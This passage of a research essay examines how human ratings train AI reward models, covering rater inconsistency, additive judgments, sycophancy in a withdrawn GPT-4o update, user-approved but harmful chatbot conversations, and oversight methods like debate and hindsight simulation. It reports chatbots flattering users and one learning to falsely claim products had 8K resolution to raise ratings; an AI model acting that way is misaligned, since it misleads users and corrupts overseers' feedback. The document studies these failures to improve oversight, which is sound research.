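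A rater may also have changed her mind. The consistency measure can't show this, because someone who chooses patient A in the first five sessions and patient B in the last five scores 50%, the same as someone who alternates. A developer should probably ignore the early answers of the rater who switched once, but the alternating rater's early answers are no worse than her later ones.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how people's answers change, giving 404 people a similar task with eight features over three to five sessions. On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers to a repeated case differed from their usual choice, and reversals were more common when the case involved more trade-offs. The researchers then fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Among the 147 people with the steadiest answers and models, the models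 became simpler over time because these participants increasingly relied on the feature they considered most important.

Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for this. People may have grown tired and stopped reading everything, which would make their early answers the better guide. Or they may have worked out what they cared about by making choices, which would make their later answers more reliable. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers conclude that developers also need to ask people for their reasons.

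The objection from ambivalence therefore succeeds for the divisive kidney cases and probably for some of the constructed preferences in PRISM, but it is less convincing for the greeting that got 10, 50 and 100. Even where it succeeds, the usual practice of collecting each rater's answer once is inadequate, because it can't distinguish ambivalence from disagreement. A hundred raters who are all torn between the nurse's plans would split about 50 to 50, and so would a hundred raters with firm but opposing views. If the raters are torn, it may not matter much which plan she gets, but if they firmly disagree, it matters a great deal, and the developer should find out whose views the nurse shares.

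Repeating a few items would separate these cases at little cost. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a project pays $5,000 for 10,000 ratings, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, so that one slip doesn't make someone look unreliable.

### Questions that people answer the same way twice

Raters can be very consistent when they judge what they see on a screen. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video-generating AI systems keep track of objects that go out of sight. Twenty crowdworkers watched two continuations of a clip and chose the better one or said they were about the same. They considered how well each continuation matched a text description, how plausible the motion was, and whether objects vanished, passed through barriers or changed colour. On repeated items, they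 gave the same answer as before 93.5% of the time.

Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *StrideWorld*, asked ten research assistants about videos of scenes in which a camera moves on command. The repeated judgments matched in these proportions:

| Question | Matching repeats |
|---|---|
| Does the camera move steadily and as commanded? | 81 of 82 |
| Do two routes end at the same place? | 95 of 100 |
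| In which of two videos does the scene keep its shape better? | 56 of 60 |

The instructions left little room for interpretation. For instance, raters had to answer that two routes ended at the same place if fixed objects such as doors were offset by no more than about 3% of the image's width between the routes' last frames. Raters who were unsure had to answer that the places were different.

The studies differ in too many other ways to show that people are reliable about what they see and unreliable about values. Zhang and colleagues admitted only crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. Wang and colleagues revised some of their instructions after pilot sessions, and for the question about shape they used only pairs in which one scene was at least twice as distorted as the other by their own measure. The kidney participants answered over two weeks, while someone who rates videos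 may see a repeat soon enough to remember it. Boerstler and colleagues also deliberately chose some cases on which people would disagree.

It also matters whether raters give scores or comparisons. A rater who gives a greeting 50 points one day and 100 the next may be using the scale differently, and might still prefer that greeting to a rude one every time. Reward models that learn from comparisons avoid this problem.

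The kidney study offers a cleaner comparison than any between studies, because the same people, in the same sessions and with the same kind of question, were almost perfectly consistent about three cases and much less so about the other three. The consistent answers were also moral judgments, and people repeated them more reliably than the crowdworkers repeated their judgments of videos. So neither the type of rater nor the subject can be the whole explanation. People are inconsistent when the considerations they care about conflict and nobody has told them how to resolve the conflict.

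This is a problem for ratings of the nurse's plans, because two plans from a competent adviser are likely to be close in overall quality and better in different respects. If one plan is better in every respect, raters will probably be consistent and agree with each other, but the developer has little need for their ratings.

### Whether judges of a whole use interactions

Even a perfectly consistent rater may only be adding up the parts. In that case, the developer gains little from showing her the whole.

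Decades ago, psychologists began testing how experts combine what they see. In *An Analysis-of-Variance Model for the Assessment of Configural Cue Utilization in Clinical Judgment* (1968), Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer had radiologists judge how likely stomach ulcers were to be malignant from various combinations of signs. A simple sum, with a fixed contribution from each sign, accounted for roughly 90% of the variation in a radiologist's judgments, leaving aside the variation due to his own inconsistency. The largest interaction (an effect of one sign that depends on others) found for any radiologist accounted for only about 3%.

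Robyn Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that sums of factors also predict outcomes well, such as how graduate students will do. They often predict better than experts do, even when every factor gets the same weight. If so, a developer might reasonably ask why she should pay people to judge wholes.

However, a sum can fit someone's judgments well even if that person isn't adding. Dawes recognised this: sums do well whenever each factor points in the same direction regardless of the others. Suppose a judge scores a life from 1 to 5 for health and from 1 to 5 for relationships, then multiplies the two scores. If all 25 combinations are equally common, the plain sum that fits her verdicts best is 3 × health + 3 × relationships - 9. It accounts for 36 of the 40 units of variance in her verdicts, which is 90%. Here are some of the lives she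 might judge:

| Health | Relationships | Judge's verdict | Best sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | -3 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 21 |

The judge thinks a life with wonderful relationships and terrible health is much worse than one that is middling in both, but the sum scores them equally. Taking logarithms before adding would recover the judge's ranking, but a developer would have no reason to try this because the plain sum already fits well.

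The redemption case, in which late success is valuable only after a hard youth, gives a similar result. The best sum accounts for 76% of the variation among the four possible lives but gets all four wrong. A sum explains none of the variation in the double agent's case, where each change of sides reverses the effect of the others. The radiologists' results therefore rule out heavy reliance on signs that reverse each other's meaning, but not the more ordinary interaction in which one part makes another count for more or less.

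The kidney data can't settle the question either. Boerstler and colleagues fitted two kinds of model to each person's answers from each session. One was a weighted sum. The other was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can represent interactions. They then compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients:

| Source of the answers | Agreement between sessions, weighted sums | Agreement between sessions, random forests |
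|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 82.7% | 79.6% |
| Artificial judge who never varies | 89.3% | 88.6% |

The artificial judge always favoured the patient who had waited longer, used the number of elderly dependents to break ties, and then continued down a fixed list. Even the models fitted to this judge's answers differed on one pair in ten, so more than half of the disagreement between a real person's weighted sums might come from the difficulty of fitting a model to about 60 answers. The weighted sums agreed with each other more than the random forests did, but a simpler model has fewer numbers to estimate, so it varies less from one small set of answers to the next. The closer agreement therefore isn't evidence that people decide by adding up weighted factors.

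The way the cases are presented may also encourage raters to add up features. The kidney participants saw lists of separate features, mostly in random combinations, with no story to connect them. A rater who reads about a marriage might use interactions between features that a rater comparing two columns of figures would not. But the simplification that Keswani and colleagues observed suggests that people who judge many cases in a row may rely on fewer features as they go on, and someone who looks mainly at one feature can't be using many interactions. Developers want raters to judge many cases, so their raters may simplify in the same way.

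People can apply a rule other than averaging if they know what it is. Wang and colleagues told their raters that a video was good only if every step of the camera's movement was steady and in the right direction. Eighteen routes stalled on at least one of their 8 to 14 steps, and the majority judged 17 of them to be bad. A rater who averaged the steps might have forgiven a single stall. Because a good step could not make up for a bad one, the verdict on a step depended on the rest of the route. But the researchers had supplied the rule, as with the agent runs judged against written criteria.

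### What training does to each kind of error

Careless answers and shared shortcuts affect a reward model in very different ways. Suppose that 90% of people would prefer plan A to plan B if they judged carefully, but half the raters answer at random. The share who choose A is then

(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.70

The Bradley-Terry formula converts a share p into a score gap of ln(p/(1 - p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. The random answers shrink the gap from the correct 2.20 to 0.85, but Plan A still gets the higher score.

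Now suppose that every rater pays attention, but a shortcut they share, such as giving too much weight to the last page, leads 60% of them to choose the worse plan. The gap settles at 0.41 in the wrong direction. These are the ranges in which the estimated gap would fall about 95% of the time:

| Number of ratings | Half the raters answer at random | Shared shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 to 1.27 in favour of the better plan | 0.01 to 0.81 in favour of the worse plan |
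| 10,000 | 0.80 to 0.89 in favour of the better plan | 0.37 to 0.45 in favour of the worse plan |

More ratings make the developer more certain of the right order in one case and of the wrong order in the other. The two pairs of requests in PluriHarms show the same contrast. The new wording of the software request changed many individual ratings but not the average, so the changes would cancel out in a large enough group of raters. If the new wording of the reactor request misled people, a larger group would only measure the mistake more precisely.

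Random answers still do harm because they shrink large gaps more than small ones. If 99% of people prefer one option, the true gap is 4.60, but it falls to 1.07 when half the raters answer at random. With the same share of random answers, the gap for an option that 90% prefer is 0.85, which is only slightly smaller. The ranking stays correct as long as raters compare whole plans, but it may not if the developer adds up scores for parts.

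For example, suppose that value is additive, and that plan A has one advantage worth 4.60 while plan B has two worth 2.20 each. Plan A is better, by 4.60 to 4.40. If the developer has raters compare one advantage at a time and half of them answer at random, she will estimate 1.07 for plan A and 1.70 for plan B. She will recommend the wrong plan, even though most raters chose the better option in each separate comparison. Values that people feel overwhelmingly strongly about, such as not losing a child, would be underestimated the most.

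Repeating questions helps a developer find random answers but not a shared shortcut, because people who always use the same shortcut give the same answer each time. Removing inconsistent raters can even make the results worse, because those who remain may be the ones using the shortcut. Suppose 80 out of 100 raters carefully compare pairs of closely matched plans and choose the better one 70% of the time. The other 20 look only at the last page, which favours the worse plan in each pair. Altogether, 56% of the answers are right, so the majority verdict is usually correct.

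The developer then shows the raters some of the pairs again. The careful raters give the same answer both times only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while the raters who look at the last page always do. If she keeps only raters who agree with themselves at least 80% of the time, she will dismiss most or all of the careful ones. If only the 20 who look at the last page remain, they will choose the worse plan every time.

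## Observation of deployed systems: approval at the time against the longer course

Raters who compare two plans for a stranger never learn how either plan turned out, but a chatbot's users can approve of a reply, act on it and experience the results. Records from deployed systems, and trials that follow people for weeks, can therefore show whether users' approval at the time matches the later results.

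### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began restoring the old version on 28 April.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened its main signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also thinks user feedback probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

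An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the older signals and 0.2 on users' approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on approval, the totals are 1.0 + 0.2w and 0.6 + 0.9w. The honest reply wins when w is below about 0.57, and the flattering one wins above that. Changing the weight can therefore change which reply wins, even if the approval data stay the same.

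The thumbs data was only one part of OpenAI's explanation. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data.

OpenAI's tests did not detect the problem. The new version did well on the company's standard evaluations of behaviour, but none of the evaluations required before a launch measured flattery. A small group of users who tried it also seemed to like it, but that test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, so it partly measured the same approval that training had rewarded. Some expert testers, who had spent a lot of time talking to the model, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

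The testers' unease is some evidence that overall judgments are useful, since the testers noticed something the itemised tests had missed. But this is one case, and we don't know how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later said that it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even if user tests looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users.

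The episode is weaker evidence about long-term effects than that promise suggests. OpenAI recognised the problem after two days of monitoring, which included user feedback, so hardly any users had time to learn how months of flattery would affect them. Approval in a small test failed to predict OpenAI's own judgment a few days later.

### Conversations that users liked and regretted

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of risk: that a user might come to believe something false, adopt value judgments that are not really her own, or act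 against her values. The researchers call these risks disempowerment potential.

Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one of the three.

Sharma and colleagues checked the classifier against human labels, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

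Some of the harm builds up over many exchanges. In most of the conversations that risked giving the user false beliefs, the risk grew as the conversation went on. A user might start with a suspicion about a colleague, receive emphatic agreement, and return with a larger theory. A rater who saw only one reply could tell that it was too agreeable, but not how much the user's beliefs had already changed.

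Sharma and colleagues classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs up than average. Users rated entire conversations, so showing people the whole conversation is not enough to correct this preference.

A high rating for a risky conversation isn't necessarily a mistake, because the classifier measured the potential for harm. Many people who ask a chatbot to write a difficult message may be happy with the result. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their results could reflect a robust desire to defer to others.

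They therefore also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In the main sample, 0.018% of conversations (about 270) showed signs of distorted action, and 0.048% (about 720) showed signs of distorted belief. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, relatives or love interests messages that Claude had written or coached. Many then returned to say they regretted it, that the message wasn't really them, or that they should have trusted their intuition. These counts are probably too low, because a user who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

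Among the rated conversations, those with signs of distorted action or value judgment had a lower share of thumbs up than average, while those in which users had adopted false beliefs still had a higher share than average. Anthropic describes the first result as a reversal of users' earlier approval, but the study compared different groups of conversations and did not track individual users' ratings over time.

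Both results also follow partly from how the researchers identified the harm. They often counted expressions of regret as signs of distorted action, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs up. They counted users thanking Claude for opening their eyes as a sign of false belief, and such thanks are already close to a thumbs up. A better test would be to have the same people rate a drafted message before sending it and again a week later. Still, the regretful users did approve of a message enough to send it and then wished they hadn't.

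### What people reported after weeks of use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports a trial that followed 981 people for 28 days. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The trial measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

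On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to the chatbot, because everyone in the trial used one and the time of year may have mattered. Loneliness also fell in the control group of a week-long study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), though on four of the seven days it was lower still among people who had just used the chatbot.

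Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and those having a bad month may have talked more. People randomly assigned to a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely and dependent than those assigned to text, but only in an analysis that held daily use constant. The voices led people to talk for longer (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text), so holding use constant leaves out part of their effect.

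Dependence is a pattern of use across many conversations. Someone could have thirty conversations in a week, each pleasant and helpful, and a rater who read only one would have no reason to object. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, examined over 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. If heavy users rate the same share of their conversations as other users do, they contribute more ratings per person. A developer who pools the ratings would then give the most weight per person to the users most likely to be dependent.

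*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring how approval itself changes. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make its replies sound friendlier and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. In a trial, each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks and rated every conversation from 0 to 100.

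In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typical of AI training overestimate long-term approval. But a comparison on the last day would still have favoured the relationship-seeking versions. At the same rate, the gap would have taken about 12 more sessions to close, and we can't tell from the trial whether it would have.

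Participants grew more attached to the chatbot even as it appealed to them less. Their sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions, although most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also came to feel less understood by the chatbot. Four weeks of conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychosocial health. Helpfulness ratings were almost the same for the warm and cold versions throughout, so those ratings alone would not have led a developer to prefer the warmer ones.

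Asking about helpfulness doesn't always avoid the problem. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal dilemmas with a chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks. Some used a chatbot that affirmed their views, some a neutral one that offered several perspectives, and some one that challenged them. Including a group that used no chatbot, the study had 1,364 participants. People rated the affirming chatbot as more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one, and felt better after using it.

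The table compares these two groups on outcomes outside the sessions. An effect of 0.20 means the groups' averages differed by a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people vary.

| Outcome | Effect of the affirming chatbot | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | -0.20 | Yes |
| Inclination to ask the chatbot for advice, relative to friends and family | 0.19 | Yes |
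| Time spent with other people | -0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | -0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |
| Seeing oneself as better than the average person | 0.06 | No |

Social satisfaction fell from 5.70 to 5.51 on a seven-point scale. This was a planned measure but not one of the study's four main outcomes, three of which showed no significant effect, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it. Lower satisfaction is also not obviously an error, since someone whose friends rarely listen may have learned what listening feels like. Ibrahim and colleagues instead attribute the drop to people holding their friends to the standard of a chatbot that agreed without having to make any effort to understand them.

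A single conversation can affect people in ways their ratings of it don't reflect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a flattering chatbot rated its replies higher and trusted it more, but became less willing to repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a related effect in 1,099 people and found that one affirming conversation did not make them blame the other person more.

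People may also follow advice that does them no measurable good. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Sharma and colleagues note that the experiment found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. This null result matters because following advice is a stronger sign of approval than pressing a button. But such a trial is too short for most career advice to show a benefit, and a nurse who retrains this year may be worse off for the first two years.

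### Training on a later verdict

All these ratings came from users judging replies about their own lives. A hired rater who reads a stranger's account of a quarrel has less reason to enjoy hearing that the stranger was right, so she may be less swayed by flattery, though she also knows less about the quarrel.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model favours disempowering replies, as users' thumbs ratings did. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies and generated 32 replies to each. A standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, then picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets. Disempowering replies should have become more common among its picks if it favoured them, and rarer if it had learned to avoid them. The rate barely changed. The AI model that labelled the replies was inconsistent, which may have hidden a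 small effect, but the result suggests that not every reward model reproduces the preference in users' ratings.

None of these studies compared a model trained on immediate ratings with one trained on judgments of the longer course. Anyone making that comparison would first have to decide what to measure. "Long-term satisfaction", OpenAI's phrase, could mean that people keep coming back, or that they look back and are glad they came. The two diverged in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where people grew more attached to a chatbot they found less engaging. A developer who rewarded return visits could end up favouring attachment.

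Experimenters have also tried collecting training data by asking people for ratings after they know the outcome. Such ratings would identify cases where someone regrets sending a message, but not cases where someone still believes a conspiracy theory. The users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them mostly remained pleased, even when they had lost money or relationships, so correcting their ratings would require information from outside their own judgment.

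Waiting longer also loses raters. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and did so again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less interaction with people and, through that, lower well-being, though an observational study can't establish that the chatbots were the cause. The second survey drew 439 responses, 108 of them from people who no longer used chatbots. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing people, but that correction can't supply the individual verdicts a developer would need as training data. Nearly two-thirds of those verdicts were missing after about a year, a much shorter period than the thirty years the nurse's plans cover.

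## Experiments on helping raters, and on evaluators that go beyond them

A developer who can't wait thirty years for the nurse's own verdict can try to make judging easier now by dividing a plan into pieces small enough to rate, showing raters a simulated outcome, or giving them specific criteria. She can also hope that an evaluator trained on imperfect ratings will judge better than the raters did.

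### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise novels without paying every rater to read a whole one. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. These two steps were repeated, usually for two more rounds, until a single summary of at most 384 tokens remained.

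Raters wrote sample summaries or chose between two summaries written by the model, and the researchers trained a reward model on the choices. Raters judged each summary only against the text it directly summarised, which after the first round consisted of other summaries. Having people read a whole book before writing or judging a summary would have cost over 50 times as much per piece of data.

To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but its average score was well below that of human summaries. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the model's work on any individual step, because errors accumulated from step to step. For example, in one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter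 makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal.

A link between distant chapters can disappear even when every rater follows the instructions correctly. Suppose that in chapter 2 a widow pays a stranger's bill at the grocer's. In chapter 30 a bank clerk gives her another month to pay her mortgage, and an attentive reader realises that he is the stranger. This returned kindness may be the point of the novel. But the summary of chapter 2 omits the bill, since the chapter is mostly about a funeral, and the rater rightly approves. The rater for chapter 30 has the earlier summaries, but they don't mention the bill, so she accepts a summary that says the widow keeps her house. At the top, a rater compares the final summary with other summaries that mention neither the bill nor the clerk, so the comparison doesn't reveal the omission.

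Wu and colleagues describe a harder case, in which love or resentment builds up through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. They suggest that a learned way of dividing the book might help with some such problems, but perhaps not all.

Dividing a whole into parts doesn't have to lose the interactions between them, however. The double agent's loyalty depends on all the stages of his life together, yet this method could still judge it correctly. Each summary would record whether he changed sides an odd or even number of times, and the next level would combine the records. But somebody has to know in advance that changes of side are what matter, and nobody who reads only chapter 2 could know that the grocer's bill matters.

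### One step of an argument at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organisation Ought divided up arguments instead of texts. An expert read a whole film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed.

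Ought analysed 49 arguments. The method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. But Ought chose the cut-offs for passing a step after seeing the results, and three other settings gave accuracies between 55% and 67%. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Judges who assessed the same step also disagreed widely.

Some of the failures resemble Moore's organic unities. In one review, the critic describes a woman called Ruth enduring an old racist at work, a man whose truck spews smoke in traffic, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her novel. As Ought points out, no single sentence reveals much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is positive. An expert therefore cannot show this with a short quotation. In another review, the words "kids" and "brats" seemed to support a false claim that the characters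 were at high school. The evidence that they were immature adults was too scattered across the review to fit in a short rebuttal.

Ought hoped that arguments with more steps would capture such nuances, but more steps also give a dishonest arguer more places to hide a mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how someone can split a claim into many steps, one of which is false, when neither side can feasibly find the false one. For example, someone might argue that an enormous number is prime by claiming, for each of millions of ranges, that the range contains no divisors. The paper proposes that the opponent estimate the probability that each step is true instead of looking for the false one. Its guarantee relies on a stability assumption, roughly that small errors in those probabilities do not change the conclusion much. This is related to the smoothness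 assumption that rules out the double agent.

People can also review an AI's answer, and then review other reviews. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), an AI model got 46% of a set of Chinese university-entrance maths questions right. People who criticised its answers reached 53%, and people who judged critiques of its answers reached 56%. A reviewer of the nurse's plan could catch a budget that spends the same money twice. But the researchers know the reviews helped because the maths questions have an answer key, and there is no answer key for whether a plan is too cautious.

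### After the whole book fits

The model that Wu and colleagues trained could read only 2,048 tokens at once. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 entire books, which can be close to 600,000 tokens long, so a novel no longer has to be divided before a model can read it.

A model that can read a whole novel may still fail to connect its chapters. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) tested models on pairs of claims about recent novels, one true and one false. Models had to label both correctly, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. They succeeded on 59.8% of pairs that a single sentence could settle, but on only 41.6% of those that required reasoning about the whole book. *Too Long, Didn’t Model* (2026) found that none of seven leading models kept a stable understanding of a novel beyond 64,000 tokens. Newer models may do better. *LongNovel*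 (2026) would be a suitable test, because its passages span consecutive chapters and finding an error in a summary requires comparing those chapters.

Summaries are still useful when people have to check the work or when there is too much material even for a model to read. According to *BooookScore* (2023), merging summaries level by level produces a more coherent result than updating a running summary, but may lose detail. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) reports that adding passages from the original during merging generally makes the result more faithful. This could restore the grocer's bill to the summary, provided that the system retrieves the right passage. Anthropic summarises individual conversations, then summarises those summaries, to detect uses of its models that are harmful only in aggregate, such as click farms. Such uses are an easier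 case than the widow's because the summaries are likely to record the same kind of request repeatedly.

Novels also allow a direct test of whether an AI judge does better with the parts or the whole. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, collected Goodreads ratings of 600 new novels averaging 121,000 tokens and held back 150 for testing. They compared a model that scored each chapter and averaged the scores, one that revised a running verdict after every chapter, and one that judged the book from a summary of the plot and characters plus some excerpts. Averaging chapter scores and judging from a summary both matched readers' ratings better than the running verdict did.

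The success of averaging doesn't show that a novel's value is additive. The model read a plot summary of the earlier chapters before scoring each new one, so it was rating parts in context. Averages can also predict people's judgments well even when people base those judgments on interactions, as the radiologists did. Judging from a summary did comparably well, even though a summary leaves out most of a book. This suggests that almost any method would detect much of the difference between popular and unpopular novels, so it's unclear how either method would handle a book that depends on hidden connections between its parts.

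The ratings may be the study's most useful feature. Hiring people to read 600 novels would be prohibitively expensive, but Goodreads users read them for enjoyment and wrote 340,000 reviews. A developer can get judgments of wholes cheaply where people already experience them for other reasons, but thirty-year plans have no comparable readership.

### Rating after a simulated outcome

Raters could also judge an interaction after seeing what it leads to. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator to produce the outcome, so nobody has to wait for it.

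In the main experiment, a customer asks a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see. The customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution. She asks some questions and decides whether to buy. An evaluator compares this interaction with another one only after a simulator has worked out whether the purchase meets her requirement. The researchers train the chatbot on these comparisons. An AI model acted as customer, simulator and evaluator to produce 10,000 training comparisons.

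With ordinary training on immediate ratings, the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Customers' satisfaction rose during training while their actual results got worse. When trained on ratings given with hindsight, the chatbot learned to say that none of the products was suitable.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. They gave one rating after deciding and another after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and -1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

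| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings would have slightly favoured the chatbot that misled people. The experiment is good evidence that the timing of a rating can matter a great deal, though participants tested the finished chatbots and did not supply the training data.

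The method works because the rating depends on a simulator's prediction instead of the customer's. A customer who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can make that guess more optimistic by lying. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes this incentive to deceive, because it isn't given the conversation and so its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

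But a chatbot can benefit from simulator errors that it cannot cause. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that everyone who moves to the coast will be happy. It will predict a happy outcome for any plan to move there, whatever the chatbot says, and training will teach the chatbot to recommend such plans. The more plans the chatbot tries, the more such errors it will find. In the shop, the simulator can check a product's features against a table, but there is no table of what happens to nurses who retrain at thirty-five. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex processes over long periods will need a more adaptive kind of simulation.

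Hindsight could help raters see an organic unity, because a rater who reads about ten hard years and what came of them has both parts of the interaction to judge. But she would be reading a short invented biography, much like the story of Jen, and might give too much weight to its ending. She would also see only one of the plan's possible futures. If a plan has a 10% chance of ending in bankruptcy, nine in ten raters will read a story without the bankruptcy.

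### Scoring by rubric

Developers can also replace the question "which is better?" with a rubric, a list of specific criteria. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) describes a popular approach in which reward models score responses on rubrics instead of general preferences. Using several different signals can reduce the problems caused by optimising only one.

A simple way to turn a rubric into a score, which Gunjal and colleagues used in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), is

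score = (w_1·c_1 + w_2·c_2 + … + w_n·c_n) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n)

Here c_i is 1 if the item meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and w_i is the weight of that criterion. Judges agree more easily on narrow questions, as the annotators of agent runs did when they had written criteria. But the formula adds up the answers, so it again treats value as additive, this time across criteria instead of stages of life.

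Suppose a rubric for the nurse's plans gives marks for retraining, living near her parents and being able to afford childcare. Two plans get full marks. In one, she retrains for a job at the hospital near her parents, who look after the children while she works. In the other, she retrains for a job two hours away and pays a nursery, and her parents live nearby but never see the children.

The developer could add a criterion about whether the parts support one another. But 20 criteria form 190 pairs that could interact, and someone has to notice which pairs matter before seeing the plans that depend on them. She could instead have a judge read the whole checklist and give one overall score, which Gunjal and colleagues also tried. The judge can then consider interactions, but two judges who agree on every item may give different scores.

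### What a language model may already know

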